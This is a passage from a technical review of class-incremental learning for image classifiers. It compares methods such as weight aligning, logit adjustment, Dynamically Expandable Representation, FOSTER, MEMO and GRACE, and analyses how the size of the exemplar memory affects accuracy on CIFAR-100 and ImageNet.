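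Zhao and colleagues credit their method's 7.9-point lead over BiC to training on all the exemplars. That may explain part of the lead, but BiC holds back the same share of its exemplars from training on the 100-class benchmark and finishes 0.3 points ahead there. They also took the competing methods' scores from the original papers, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

On CIFAR-100 the methods are much closer. Averaged over all steps but the first, weight aligning scored 64.5% with ten steps, BiC 63.5% and iCaRL 61.6%. With 20 steps, EEIL scored 63.4% against weight aligning's 62.6%, though it used more varied random changes to the training images.

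### Logit adjustment: correcting for class frequency during training

BiC and weight aligning correct the last layer after it has become biased. Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues developed for datasets with rare and common classes, is meant to prevent the bias during training. Huang and colleagues adapted it to learning from a stream of data.

They start from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a class given an image is

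$$P(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P(x \mid y)\, P(y) .$$

The first factor describes what images of the class look like. The second is how often the class occurs in training, and in their analysis it accounts for all of the imbalance between classes. Huang and colleagues prove that dropping the second factor and picking the class with the highest $P(x \mid y)$ gives the lowest possible error when every class counts equally. The proof assumes that each class's appearance doesn't change over time.

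To make the network learn only the first factor, they add the logarithm of each class's frequency $\pi_k$ to its logit during training:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,o_y + \tau \log \pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{\,o_k + \tau \log \pi_k}} .$$

The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the adjustment. At test time, the network uses the plain logits $o_k$.

In the last of ten CIFAR-100 steps, if half of each batch comes from the ten new classes and half from the 90 old ones, each new class appears nine times as often as each old class. For an image that could equally well show a cup (an old class) or a fork (a new one), ordinary training on these batches teaches the network to score "fork" higher by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. With $\tau = 1$, the added terms already supply that difference, so the network can learn equal logits for the two classes.

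Huang and colleagues estimate the frequencies by counting labels in recent batches, so the method doesn't need to be told when a step begins. Added to plain replay, it beat the best competing method on CIFAR-10 by 4.6 points in single-pass training. But the adjustment can correct only for how often the old classes appear. If the few stored exemplars of cups don't represent cups well, the network's estimate of $P(x \mid y)$ for that class will still be poor.

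Logit adjustment doesn't always help this much. *Server-Side Surrogate Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) studies federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. On CIFAR-10, logit adjustment raised average incremental accuracy from 72.6% to 73.3%.

Deng and colleagues' offset is a version of the same correction, applied after training. They choose the offset so that the network's average probability for the latest step's classes matches those classes' known share, which is 10% in the last of ten equal steps. They fit it on 500 images held out from training. Unlike BiC, this method requires knowing how common the latest classes will be at test time.

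### What a single factor cannot repair

Weight aligning is now a standard part of other methods. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods whose usual code already includes it, among them iCaRL and Dynamically Expandable Representation. The paper split CIFAR-100 into uneven steps of 1 to 15 classes and found that full aligning can overcorrect when few classes arrive. The average length of one or two weight vectors is an unreliable estimate of the general bias. If only one class arrives, aligning gives its vector exactly the old average length, even if it should be longer.

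Their remedy is to apply only part of the correction in small steps. The new vectors are multiplied by

$$\gamma_t = (1-\eta_t) + \eta_t\,\gamma ,$$

where $\eta_t$ rises towards 1 as the number of new classes grows. With $\gamma = 0.625$ and $\eta_t = 0.5$, for example, the factor is about 0.81. This change raised iCaRL's final accuracy from 45.3% to 49.2%, but that of Dynamically Expandable Representation only from 60.0% to 60.2%. The gain for iCaRL is odd, because its class means don't use the head's weights. Either Xu and colleagues scored iCaRL by its head, or the benefit came through distillation from a better-aligned teacher.

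Weight aligning also can't change the ranking among the old classes, because it applies one factor to all the new ones. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, found that even with weight aligning, networks recognise the earliest classes less often than more recent old classes with the same number of exemplars. They argue that the timing of the images matters as well as their number. If cups arrived in the first step and bowls in the third, the network last trained on large numbers of cups longer ago, and images of other classes have been pushing the "cup" logit down since then.

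Ma and Zhu therefore keep a running score $Q_k$ for each class, which rises when an image of the class appears and falls when an image of another class does. Recent images count for more. The score then controls how strongly the loss pushes each wrong class down:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{o_y}}{e^{o_y} + a \sum_{k \neq y} \left( Q_k / Q_{\max} \right)^r e^{o_k}} .$$

$Q_{\max}$ is the upper limit of the score, and the constant $a$ makes the loss equal to ordinary cross-entropy when classes are balanced and evenly mixed over time. With $r = 1$ and equal logits, a class with half the score of another is pushed down half as much as the other.

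On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, with 2,000 exemplars, this raised the final accuracy of plain replay from 42.4% to 47.6% at the best setting. The strength has to be tuned, because accuracy fell below 39% with $r = 5$. The loss also raised the final accuracy of Dynamically Expandable Representation from 50.8% to 53.8% with 20 exemplars per class, so it corrects something that weight aligning does not.

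Aligning also can't make up for missing exemplars. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Study of Class-Incremental Radio Frequency Fingerprint Recognition Without Storing Exemplars*, identify radio transmitters by small hardware imperfections that show up in their signals. Without exemplars, the accuracy of the original weight-aligning method dropped quickly as new transmitters arrived. Their own method also uses aligning, but does so when it extends the head at the start of a step. To retain the old classes, it relies on a frozen, pretrained feature extractor and on artificial features sampled from a statistical summary of each class.

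The most basic limit of weight aligning, or any other rescaling of the head, is that it cannot restore distinctions the features have lost. This may be why weight aligning does poorly on CIFAR-100 when the network first learns 50 classes and then the rest in ten steps of five. With an 18-layer network and 20 exemplars per class, its average incremental accuracy was 57.86%, against 64.04% for PODNet, which uses distillation to preserve the network's intermediate features as well as its outputs.

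Small steps alone don't explain the poor result, because weight aligning averaged 64.3% and PODNet only 51.2% when the same network started from zero and learned two classes at a time. A more likely explanation is that a network first trained on 50 classes already has good features to protect, while one that starts with two classes still has to learn most of its features and does worse if a method holds them in place.

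## Dynamically Expandable Representation: freezing old features and adding new ones

Weight aligning corrects only the classifier head. PODNet protects the features by limiting how far they can move, but this can make new classes harder to learn. Any method with a single feature extractor faces this conflict, because the same weights have to serve old and new classes. Dynamically Expandable Representation (*DER*; Yan, Xie and He, 2021) avoids it by freezing the extractors from earlier steps and training a new one alongside them at each step.

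### One step in two stages

Suppose the network has learned cups and plates, and images of forks and spoons arrive. The first stage trains the new features:

1. The learner freezes the existing extractor, including the stored averages that its normalisation layers use to rescale their inputs.
2. It adds a second extractor, which starts as a copy of the first.
3. It joins the two feature vectors end to end and connects them to a head for all four classes. The head keeps its old weights for the old features and starts with random weights everywhere else.
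4. It trains the new extractor and the head on the new images and the exemplars.

After $t$ steps, the head receives the features of all $t$ extractors:

$$u_t(x) = \big[\phi_1(x),\, \phi_2(x),\, \dots,\, \phi_t(x)\big] .$$

A ResNet-18 produces 512 features per image, so after ten steps the head receives 5,120. If the first extractor learned to detect handles and rims, it still detects them in exactly the same way after the tenth step.

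The second stage deals with recency bias. The learner freezes all extractors, discards the head, and trains a new one from random weights on a subset with the same number of images from each class. This step replaces corrections such as weight aligning.

### An extra loss for the new extractor

The old features may already partly separate old classes from new ones, so the loss on the full head doesn't force the new extractor to learn much about the difference. Yan and colleagues therefore attach a temporary second head to the new extractor alone, with one output for each new class and a single output for all the old classes together. In the example, its three outputs are "fork", "spoon" and "old".

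If $p$ denotes the probabilities from the full head and $q$ those from the temporary one, the loss for an image with label $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda_a \log q_{y'}(x) ,$$

where $y'$ equals $y$ for a new class and "old" for any old class.

Grouping the old classes also reduces the class imbalance. In the last of ten CIFAR-100 steps, the temporary head is trained on 2,000 images labeled "old" and 500 of each new class. It doesn't train the new extractor to distinguish between old classes such as cups and plates, but the first extractor already does that.

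The exact weight of the extra loss, $\lambda_a$, matters little. Average incremental accuracy stayed between 74.1% and 74.6% for weights from 0.1 to 5, and fell to 73.5% at 10. Yan and colleagues set the weight to 1.

### Pruning with learned masks

A ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, so adding a full one at every step brings the model to 112 million weights after ten steps and 560 million after fifty. To limit this growth, Yan and colleagues prune each new extractor while it trains.

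Each layer of an image network produces a set of channels, which are maps showing where in the image a certain pattern occurs. The method multiplies each channel $i$ by a mask between 0 and 1,

$$m_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,e_i}} ,$$

where training adjusts $e_i$ and a schedule sets $s$. At the start of each pass over the data, $s$ is close to zero and every mask is near 0.5. By the end of the pass $s$ is large, which pushes the masks towards 0 or 1. With $s = 0.1$, for example, values of 0.5 and −0.5 for $e_i$ give masks of 0.51 and 0.49. With $s = 10$, they give 0.993 and 0.007.

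A further term in the loss penalises the share of weights still in use:

$$L_S = \frac{\sum_l K_l\, M_{l-1} M_l}{\sum_l K_l\, c_{l-1} c_l} .$$

Here $c_l$ is the number of channels in layer $l$, $M_l$ is the sum of their masks, and $K_l$ is the size of the layer's filters. The formula multiplies the numbers for neighbouring layers because every weight links a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. Halving the channels throughout the network therefore removes about three quarters of the weights. When training ends, the learner rounds the masks to 0 or 1 and deletes the channels with a mask of 0.

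The table gives the number of weights for CIFAR-100, averaged over all steps.

| Number of steps | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.6 million | 2.9 million |
| 10 | 61.6 million | 5.0 million |
| 20 | 117.6 million | 7.2 million |
| 50 | 285.6 million | 10.2 million |

Even with 50 extractors, the pruned model is on average smaller than one ordinary ResNet-18, but it still grows with each step. The averages imply that a step adds roughly 0.96 million weights when it brings 20 classes and 0.40 million when it brings two, so a step with a tenth as many classes still adds about 40% as many weights.

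### Accuracy as the number of steps grows

Yan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, starting from zero classes and storing 2,000 exemplars. They ran the competing methods with the same ResNet-18 and averaged the results over three class orders. The scores are average incremental accuracies in percent.

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 71.14 | 65.27 | 61.20 | 56.08 |
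| Weight aligning | 72.81 | 69.46 | 67.33 | 64.32 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation, pruned | 75.55 | 74.64 | 73.98 | 72.05 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation, unpruned | 76.80 | 75.36 | 74.09 | 72.41 |
| Joint training | 80.40 | 80.41 | 81.49 | 81.74 |

Going from five steps to 50 lowers iCaRL's score by 15 points and weight aligning's by 8.5, but pruned DER's by only 3.5. With a single extractor, each additional step can damage the old features, whereas DER changes each extractor during only one step. The gap is wider at the end of training, when pruned DER's accuracy after 50 steps is 58.66%, compared with 42.75% for the best earlier method.

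DER also does well when the model learns half of the classes in the first step, a setting where weight aligning is weak. With 50 initial classes followed by ten steps of five classes each, its average accuracy was 72.45%, eight points higher than PODNet's.

On full ImageNet, DER has a modest lead over weight aligning. After the final step, accuracy was 58.6% for pruned DER and 60.2% for unpruned DER, compared with 55.6% for weight aligning. Averaged over the ten steps, pruned DER led by only about one point.

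### Where the gain comes from

Yan and colleagues switched off the parts one at a time on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, without pruning.

| Version | Average incremental accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One extractor | 61.84% | 40.81% |
| A new extractor for each step | 73.26% | 63.07% |
| The same, with the auxiliary loss | 75.36% | 65.34% |

Adding extractors accounts for most of the improvement, raising final accuracy by 22 points. The expanded model is also far larger, but size can't be the main reason for the gain, because the pruned version averages 74.64% accuracy with fewer than half the weights of one ResNet-18.

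They also measured the quality of the features separately from the head's. After each step, they retrained the head on all the data seen so far, including images that a real learner would have discarded. They then tested each group of classes on its own, so a cup could be mistaken for a plate in the same group but not for a fork in another, and recorded how the group's accuracy had changed since the network first learned it.

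On average, accuracy fell by 3.18 points with weight aligning, 4.14 with iCaRL and 16.27 with PODNet, but rose by 1.36 points with Dynamically Expandable Representation. Accuracy can rise because the method keeps all the old features and later extractors add new ones, some of which also help with old classes. For example, a feature learned for spoon handles may help the model recognize cups.

DER also improved accuracy on new classes. Yan and colleagues measured accuracy on each group of classes just after the model learned it, and compared this with the accuracy of a network trained from random weights on the same data. DER was 1.49 points better than this reference, weight aligning was 0.82 points better, and iCaRL was 4.91 points worse.

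These figures show that the features stop deteriorating, but the model may still forget old classes. The test supplies each image's group and trains the head on all the old data, neither of which is available to a class-incremental learner.

### What still depends on the exemplars

Freezing preserves what the first extractor learned about cups and plates, but that extractor has never been trained on forks, so the second extractor has to supply most of the features that separate cups from forks. It trains on hundreds of forks, but the only cups in its training data are the exemplars. If those are all white, it may learn that white things aren't forks.

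The head has the same problem. In the last of ten steps, a balanced subset can contain only about 22 different images per old class. Without pruning, the learner must use roughly 2,200 images to set 512,000 weights, one for each pairing of 5,120 features and 100 classes.

Surprisingly, this reduces accuracy only slightly. When Yan and colleagues trained the head on all the old data instead, average incremental accuracy rose from 74.64% to 76.14%, still about four points below joint training. The remaining gap probably comes from the features, since no extractor has trained on the full data of classes from two different steps. Unlike adding extractors, storing more exemplars would help with both the head and the features.

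### FOSTER: compressing back to one network

Later work has mostly looked for other ways to limit the growth. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* reports that the pruning code was not public, and that pruning saved little and reduced accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Yan and colleagues' figures for ResNet-18, though they also found that pruning lost more accuracy with the smaller 32-layer network that most papers use. With that network, pruning lowered average accuracy from 71.29% to 69.41% with ten steps and from 70.58% to 67.29% with 50, presumably because a small network has fewer weights it can lose. The CIFAR-100 comparisons below all use the unpruned method with this smaller network, which has 0.46 million weights.

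Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *FOSTER*, add an extractor at each step and then merge everything into one network again. They start from gradient boosting, a technique that builds a model as a sum of parts and trains each part to correct the errors of the sum so far. The old network stays frozen, and the new extractor $\phi$ adds a correction to its logits:

$$o_k = \begin{cases} o_k^{\text{old}} + v_k^\top \phi(x) & \text{if } k \text{ is an old class} \\ v_k^\top \phi(x) & \text{if } k \text{ is a new class.} \end{cases}$$

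Suppose the old network gives a stored image of a cup a logit of 2 for "cup" and 3 for "plate". If the new part contributes 2 and −1, the totals are 4 and 2, and the network now classifies the image correctly.

The logits of new classes don't use any of the old features. Wang and colleagues argue that an extractor that never trained on a class may contribute mostly noise about it, and that the noise grows with the number of old extractors. Yan and colleagues measured a gain on new classes, which suggests that any such harm is small on CIFAR-100.

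If the old network already classified every exemplar perfectly, there would be no error for the new extractor to correct, so it would learn nothing about old classes. Wang and colleagues therefore also give the new extractor a temporary head, but theirs has to distinguish all the classes, old and new. They also distil from the old network and rescale the logits during training to counter recency bias.

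In the compression stage, a single network is trained to reproduce the outputs of the two-part model, with extra weight on classes that have few images. The learner holds three extractors during this stage, two in the frozen two-part model and one in the new network, and keeps only the new one afterwards. Wang and colleagues report that compression reduces accuracy very little.

In their main result, Wang and colleagues report that FOSTER averages 72.90% on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, against 69.74% for Dynamically Expandable Representation. This lead almost certainly comes from AutoAugment, a set of strong automatic image distortions that they used in training. Their score for Dynamically Expandable Representation is identical to the one in Zhou and colleagues' survey, where every method was trained with only basic cropping, flipping and colour changes. With those basic changes, FOSTER averaged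 66.49%, about three points below Dynamically Expandable Representation. *Grow, Assess, Compress* (Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dynamically Expandable Representation reaches 77.12% when it is also trained with AutoAugment.

Compression also relies on the exemplars, because the new network can learn the old classes' outputs only from images the learner still has. FOSTER's final accuracy after a base of 50 classes and five further steps was 53.5% with five exemplars per class and 71.4% with 200.

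### MEMO: sharing the early layers

*A Model or 603 Exemplars* proposes MEMO (memory-efficient expandable model), which is based on a comparison of ten extractors trained in ten successive steps. Given the same images, the extractors produced very similar outputs in their early layers and widely different ones in their last layers. The early layers also had smaller gradients and changed less during training. Early layers tend to detect general patterns such as edges, which are useful for almost any class, so storing ten versions of them wastes memory.

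MEMO keeps one copy of the early layers, $\phi_g$, and adds only a new version of the last group of layers at each step:

$$u_t(x) = \big[\phi_{s,1}(\phi_g(x)),\, \dots,\, \phi_{s,t}(\phi_g(x))\big] .$$

After ten steps, MEMO has 3.62 million weights, 21% fewer than the 4.60 million in Dynamically Expandable Representation. The reduction is limited because most of the weights are in the last group.

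Sharing layers also brings back a conflict that separate extractors avoid. If the shared layers keep training, the frozen last layers receive inputs they weren't trained on, but if the shared layers are frozen after the first step, every later class has to rely on shared features learned from only the first few classes.

On CIFAR-100, whether it was better to freeze the shared layers or keep training them depended on the number of classes in the first step. Training them worked better with ten classes, and freezing them worked better with 50. In both cases, it was best to freeze the last layers from earlier steps. With 20 classes, training and freezing the shared layers worked about equally well.

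### GRACE: deciding when to grow

GRACE, which Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues published in March 2026, decides at each step whether to merge, whereas FOSTER always merges and Dynamically Expandable Representation never does. GRACE trains a new extractor as Dynamically Expandable Representation does, with the same auxiliary loss, and then checks whether the most recent of the older extractors still has room for more classes.

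The check measures how many independent directions that extractor's features use. GRACE collects the features of all available images in a matrix, subtracts their mean, and computes the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe how much the features vary in each direction. It turns them into shares $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ and calculates the effective rank,

$$\text{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) .$$

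If four features vary equally in two directions and not at all in the other two, the shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the effective rank is 2. Dividing the rank by the number of features gives a score of 0.5, which means the features use half of the available directions.

If the score reaches a threshold, GRACE keeps both extractors and permanently freezes the older one. Otherwise it merges the two. Each merge loses a little information, so GRACE lowers the threshold after every merge to make growth more likely next time. It resets the threshold after the model grows.

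The merged extractor starts from a weighted average of the two sets of weights, then learns to reproduce both the logits and the features of the larger model. The older extractor counts for more in the average if it covers many classes or exemplars are scarce.

Without this starting point, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten steps fell from 71.44% to 61.68%. Replacing the weighting formula with a simple average of the two sets of weights gave 70.64%, so the formula adds less than a percentage point.

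The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-100, split into ten steps, with 2,000 exemplars. Within each study, all methods used the same basic image augmentation. Each cell gives average incremental accuracy, then final accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Weights after ten steps | Zhou and colleagues | Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 0.46 million | 64.4 / 49.5 | 65.1 / 48.6 |
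| FOSTER | 0.46 million | 66.5 / 53.2 | 66.9 / 54.2 |
| MEMO | 3.62 million | 70.2 / 58.5 | 69.0 / 56.9 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 4.60 million | 69.7 / 58.6 | 71.2 / 60.5 |
| GRACE | 2.30 million | – | 71.4 / 60.8 |

None of DER's successors is clearly more accurate, but they produce smaller models. FOSTER is three to four points less accurate on average, but its model never grows. MEMO matches DER in one study and trails it by two points in the other. GRACE matches DER with half the weights, although its threshold was tuned on CIFAR-100 itself. These model sizes exclude the exemplars, which also take up memory.

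GRACE saves the most feature extractors when classes arrive in many small steps. With a base of 50 CIFAR-100 classes and two more per step, it kept the equivalent of seven extractors, while Dynamically Expandable Representation kept 26. GRACE's average accuracy was 0.3 points higher, but its final accuracy was 0.9 points lower.

On ImageNet-100 in 20 steps, where every extractor was a full ResNet-18, GRACE averaged 73.5% and Dynamically Expandable Representation 73.7%, while FOSTER's single network reached 63.1%. But GRACE needed 12 extractors, and the method sets no limit on that number as more classes arrive.

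## What happens as a fixed memory is divided among more classes

Dynamically Expandable Representation and its successors let the network grow, but the exemplar memory in these comparisons stays the same size. On CIFAR-100 it holds 2,000 images throughout, so each class's share shrinks from 200 images after ten classes to 20 after a hundred. Accuracy falls over the same steps, but only partly because of the smaller share.

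### When a memory counts as full

Rebuffi and colleagues designed iCaRL to keep $K/t$ exemplars per class so that the learner always uses the whole memory. In the usual benchmark, the first step introduces ten classes with 5,000 images, but the memory holds only 2,000. The memory is therefore full after one step, and the learner deletes old exemplars at every later step to make room for new ones.

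With two classes per step, iCaRL starts deleting images slightly later. The first four classes have exactly 2,000 training images in total, so it can keep them all until the third step.

Under other storage rules, the memory fills up at different times. A reservoir with 2,000 slots is full after the first 2,000 images of the stream. A memory that stores 20 exemplars per class fills up at the hundredth class if it is capped at 2,000 exemplars, and keeps growing with each new class if it has no cap.

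The first deletion need not cause a sudden drop in accuracy. If the capped memory goes from 100 classes to 110, each class's share falls from 20 exemplars to about 18. Under iCaRL's rule, adding $s$ classes to $t$ old ones hands over a fraction

$$\frac{s}{t+s}$$

of the memory to the new classes. With ten classes per step, that is half the memory after the second step, a third after the third and a tenth after the tenth. The largest cut comes first, when each class still has plenty of exemplars.

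Published accuracy curves decline gradually. Zhao and colleagues tested weight aligning on CIFAR-100 in five steps and measured successive accuracy drops of 8.0, 6.8, 5.6 and 3.9 points. But this experiment can't show whether the decline changes when stored examples are first deleted, because the memory is full from the first step, leaving no earlier period for comparison.

Accuracy can also drop steeply in the early steps without any deletion, so such a drop doesn't prove that deletion caused it. Masana and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet in 25 steps of 40 classes, keeping 20 exemplars per class with no cap on total memory, so the learner never deleted any. Plain replay still lost a lot of accuracy in the first four steps and then levelled off. A proper test of deletion would compare a capped memory, as classes are added beyond its limit, with an uncapped one on the same classes.

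A method's performance can also start to decline long after the memory is full, when each class has very few exemplars left. Masana and colleagues split the faces of 1,000 people into 25 steps, with 5,000 exemplars in total. EEIL was competitive for 13 steps and then declined. By that point it had been trained on 520 people and had fewer than ten exemplars of each. Masana and colleagues warn that EEIL's balanced fine-tuning can overfit when the exemplars represent their classes poorly, which may explain the decline.

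### The share of each class

The table shows what 2,000 exemplars amount to on CIFAR-100, where each new class arrives with 500 images.

| Classes already learned | Exemplars per old class | New-class images for each old-class exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 50 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 22 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 25 |

The last column gives the ratio of training images for one new class to exemplars for one old class in the next step. This ratio equals $500\,t/K$, so the imbalance grows in proportion to the number of classes. iCaRL reduces the number of exemplars per class only after training, so the tenth of ten steps still has about 22 exemplars of each old class.

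Every step after the first trains on 5,000 new images and 2,000 exemplars, so old classes always supply 29% of the images. Those exemplars cover half of the classes seen so far in the second step and 90% of them by the tenth.

If the sequence continued, each class would have two exemplars at 1,000 classes and one at 2,000, and beyond that some classes would have none.

### What a smaller share does to training

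Recency bias grows as each class's share of the memory shrinks. On ImageNet, BiC trailed EEIL for the first two incremental steps, then overtook it and steadily widened its lead. Wu and colleagues say this is because the imbalance between old and new classes grows and BiC corrects it better. Recency bias is the easiest harm of a small share to repair, because rescaling the classifier head removes much of it.

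Rescaling can't make up for images that the memory no longer contains. Suppose one cup photograph in twenty shows the cup from above. The chance that $m$ randomly chosen exemplars include no such photograph is about

$$0.95^m .$$

If 5% of the training photos of cups are taken from above, the chance that a random selection of exemplars includes none of them is practically zero with 200 exemplars, 13% with 40 and 36% with 20. Without any, the network may forget that cups can look like this, and later learn that round things seen from above are plates or bowls.

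An experiment by Subedi helps separate this loss of variety from the imbalance. After the first step, each training batch contained 128 new images and 64 exemplars, however large the memory was. Old classes therefore had the same total weight in training throughout, while the number of different exemplars varied.

| Exemplars in the active set | Exemplars drawn per batch | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
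| 500 | 64 | 34.0% |
| 2,000 | 64 | 44.0% |
| 4,000 | 64 | 47.3% |
| 2,000 | 32 | 42.5% |
| 2,000 | 128 | 44.2% |

Going from 500 exemplars to 4,000 raised accuracy by 13 points, while replaying the same 2,000 exemplars four times as often raised it by less than two points. In this range, variety appears to matter much more than repetition. But the larger memories also gave Subedi's method better class means and more candidates to choose from, so not all of the 13 points come from training on more varied images.

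Storing unusual images is also riskier when each class has a small share of the memory. Masana and colleagues tested plain replay on CIFAR-100 with two ways of choosing exemplars, keeping either the images whose class the network was least certain about or those it was most certain about. After two of ten steps, the two gave almost the same accuracy, 57.9% and 57.6%. After ten steps, the least certain images gave 21.8% and the most certain gave 29.0%. The network had 200 exemplars of each old class to train on in the second step, and only 22 in the tenth. Masana and colleagues suggest that images near the centre of a class become more important when the class has few exemplars.

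A smaller share also makes iCaRL's estimates of the class means noisier, but this reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Rebuffi and colleagues compared exemplar means with true class means at several memory sizes. The two classified about equally well with 1,000 or more exemplars in total, even though 1,000 leaves only ten per class by the end.

Accuracy with the true means also improved as the memory grew. Those means use every training image regardless of memory size, so the improvement must have come from better features, which the network learned by training on more exemplars.

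Distillation may suffer too. With fewer cup exemplars, the loss compares the old and new networks' outputs on fewer images of cups. The old network is also a worse teacher, because it learned to separate cups from later classes using only a few of those images. Meanwhile, training relies more on distillation as classes are added. Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues weight the distillation loss by the proportion of classes that are old, which rises from 0.5 in the second of ten steps to 0.9 in the last, while the weight of the classification loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

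In Zhao and colleagues' five-step experiment, however, distillation became more useful as each class's share of the memory shrank, as long as weight aligning corrected the recency bias. It added 1.2 points at 40 classes and 8.4 at 100. The growing need for a teacher apparently outweighed any loss in the teacher's quality. The distillation loss also applies to new images, whose number doesn't fall.

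### How much of the fall is the memory's fault

Telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling 20 apart, even with unlimited memory. Zhao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this matters. With weight aligning, accuracy fell from 83.5% at 20 classes to 59.2% at 100, a loss of 24.3 points. The same kind of network reached 70.1% when it trained on all 100 classes at once:

$$\underbrace{83.5 - 59.2}_{24.3} \;=\; \underbrace{83.5 - 70.1}_{13.4} \;+\; \underbrace{70.1 - 59.2}_{10.9} .$$

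The learner would therefore lose about 13 of the 24 points even if it stored every image. It loses the other 11 because it learns in steps with a limited memory.

This split has several weaknesses. The first 20 classes may be easier or harder than average, which would change the 13.4 points. The 10.9 points include the effects of both a small memory and four network updates, which the comparison can't separate. The two parts also interact in practice, so they don't simply add up. A poor set of cup exemplars does little harm if the only other class is bicycles, but more once the network has to recognise bowls, mugs and vases.

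The proportions also depend on the method. Masana and colleagues' networks started at 80.7% accuracy with ten classes. With all the data kept and the same network trained further at each step, accuracy fell to 66.3% at 100 classes. With plain replay and 2,000 exemplars, it fell to 37.9%. The harder task therefore accounts for 14 of the 43 points lost with plain replay, about a third, but more than half of the points lost with weight aligning. A better method reduces only the drop in accuracy that comes from learning in steps, so the harder task accounts for a larger share of what remains.

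The network that scored 66.3% also went through ten successive rounds of training, yet it did far better than plain replay. Repeated updates do limited harm as long as each one can use all the old data.

### More steps with the same memory

With a small memory, repeated updates lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' weight aligning reached a final accuracy of 65.1% when CIFAR-100 arrived in two steps, and 59.2% when it arrived in five. Both learners finished with 20 exemplars per class, so the difference can't be due to the size of the final memory.

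With each extra step, training may again change features that the old classes depend on. When steps are smaller, the network also trains on the full data of fewer classes at once. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 classes. In two steps of 50, about half of these pairs arrive together, so the network sees all 500 images of each class in the pair. The proportion falls to 19% in five steps, 9% in ten and 1% in fifty. For every other pair, the network has to learn the difference from only a few exemplars of at least one of the classes.

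The comparison between two steps and five doesn't control for the number of exemplars per old class. In its last step, the two-step learner trains with 40 exemplars of each old class, while the five-step learner has 25. Some of the 5.9-point difference may come from this gap in exemplars.

A comparison between five steps and 50 has less of this problem, because the last step uses 25 exemplars per old class with five steps and about 20 with 50. As the steps increased from five to 50, iCaRL lost far more accuracy than Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER) with the same number of exemplars, most likely because iCaRL keeps updating features that DER freezes.

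### Fixed total against fixed per-class memory

Masana and colleagues ran plain replay on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, both with a fixed total memory and with a constant number of exemplars per class, which doesn't shrink as classes are added. The table gives accuracy over all classes seen so far, with the number of exemplars per old class used in that step's training in brackets.

| Rule | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
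|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 exemplars in total | 65.7% (200) | 51.7% (50) | 37.9% (22) |
| 20 exemplars per class | 49.9% (20) | 38.9% (20) | 34.6% (20) |

Even with 20 exemplars per class throughout, accuracy falls by 15 points between the second step and the tenth. More classes and more updates are therefore enough to cause a large decline, even without a drop in the number of exemplars per class.

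Accuracy falls further under the fixed total, by 28 points, but only because it starts much higher. The early steps have up to ten times as many exemplars, and this advantage gradually disappears. The fixed total does no worse at any point in the table.

After ten steps, the fixed total is still 3.3 points ahead, although the last step had almost the same number of exemplars under both rules. The larger early memory may have left the network with better features. Individual runs vary by about two points, so the plain replay result alone would be weak evidence for this, but several other methods show the same pattern. The next table compares final accuracies for ten equal steps and for a base of 50 classes followed by ten steps of five.

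| Method | Ten equal steps: fixed total | Ten equal steps: 20 per class | 50-class base: fixed total | 50-class base: 20 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 37.9% | 34.6% | 39.0% | 37.5% |
| EEIL | 41.9% | 38.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| BiC | 42.0% | 36.5% | 47.0% | 45.1% |
| iCaRL | 33.5% | 34.6% | 43.4% | 42.4% |

With the 50-class base, the fixed total leads by only one to two points. This is consistent with the lead coming from the early steps, because after 50 classes the fixed total holds 40 exemplars per class, only twice as many as the other rule.

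BiC gains the most from the fixed total when the steps are equal. It holds out a tenth of its exemplars, which is only two per class under the per-class rule but 20 per class early on under the fixed total. Unlike the other methods, iCaRL is slightly less accurate under the fixed total in ten equal steps, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

If a device has a set amount of storage, these results favour using all of it from the start. The per-class rule leaves most of the space empty in the early steps, with no benefit. A designer can also add storage later. iCaRL needs no retraining for this, because it stops deleting exemplars until the new space is full. But it cannot recover images it has already deleted, so the timing of an expansion matters, as Masana and colleagues point out.

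### How accuracy depends on the size of the memory

Masana and colleagues also varied the number of exemplars per class on CIFAR-100, learned in ten steps. BiC gained 6.2 points when the number rose from 10 to 20, and another 4.8 when it rose from 20 to 40. Once all 100 classes have been learned, the first increase adds 1,000 stored images and the second adds 2,000, so the gain per thousand images drops from 6.2 points to 2.4.

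With 160 exemplars per class, about a third of the training data, BiC and EEIL came close to joint training. With fewer than five, they did worse than a network that stored no images and froze the old classes' weight vectors during training. A few exemplars per class produce small, repetitive gradients, while the new classes produce large ones that can badly distort the head.

iCaRL behaves differently. It does better than BiC and EEIL when there are very few exemplars, but it gains less from additional ones and stays further below joint training. The best method can therefore change with the size of the memory, even on the same dataset.

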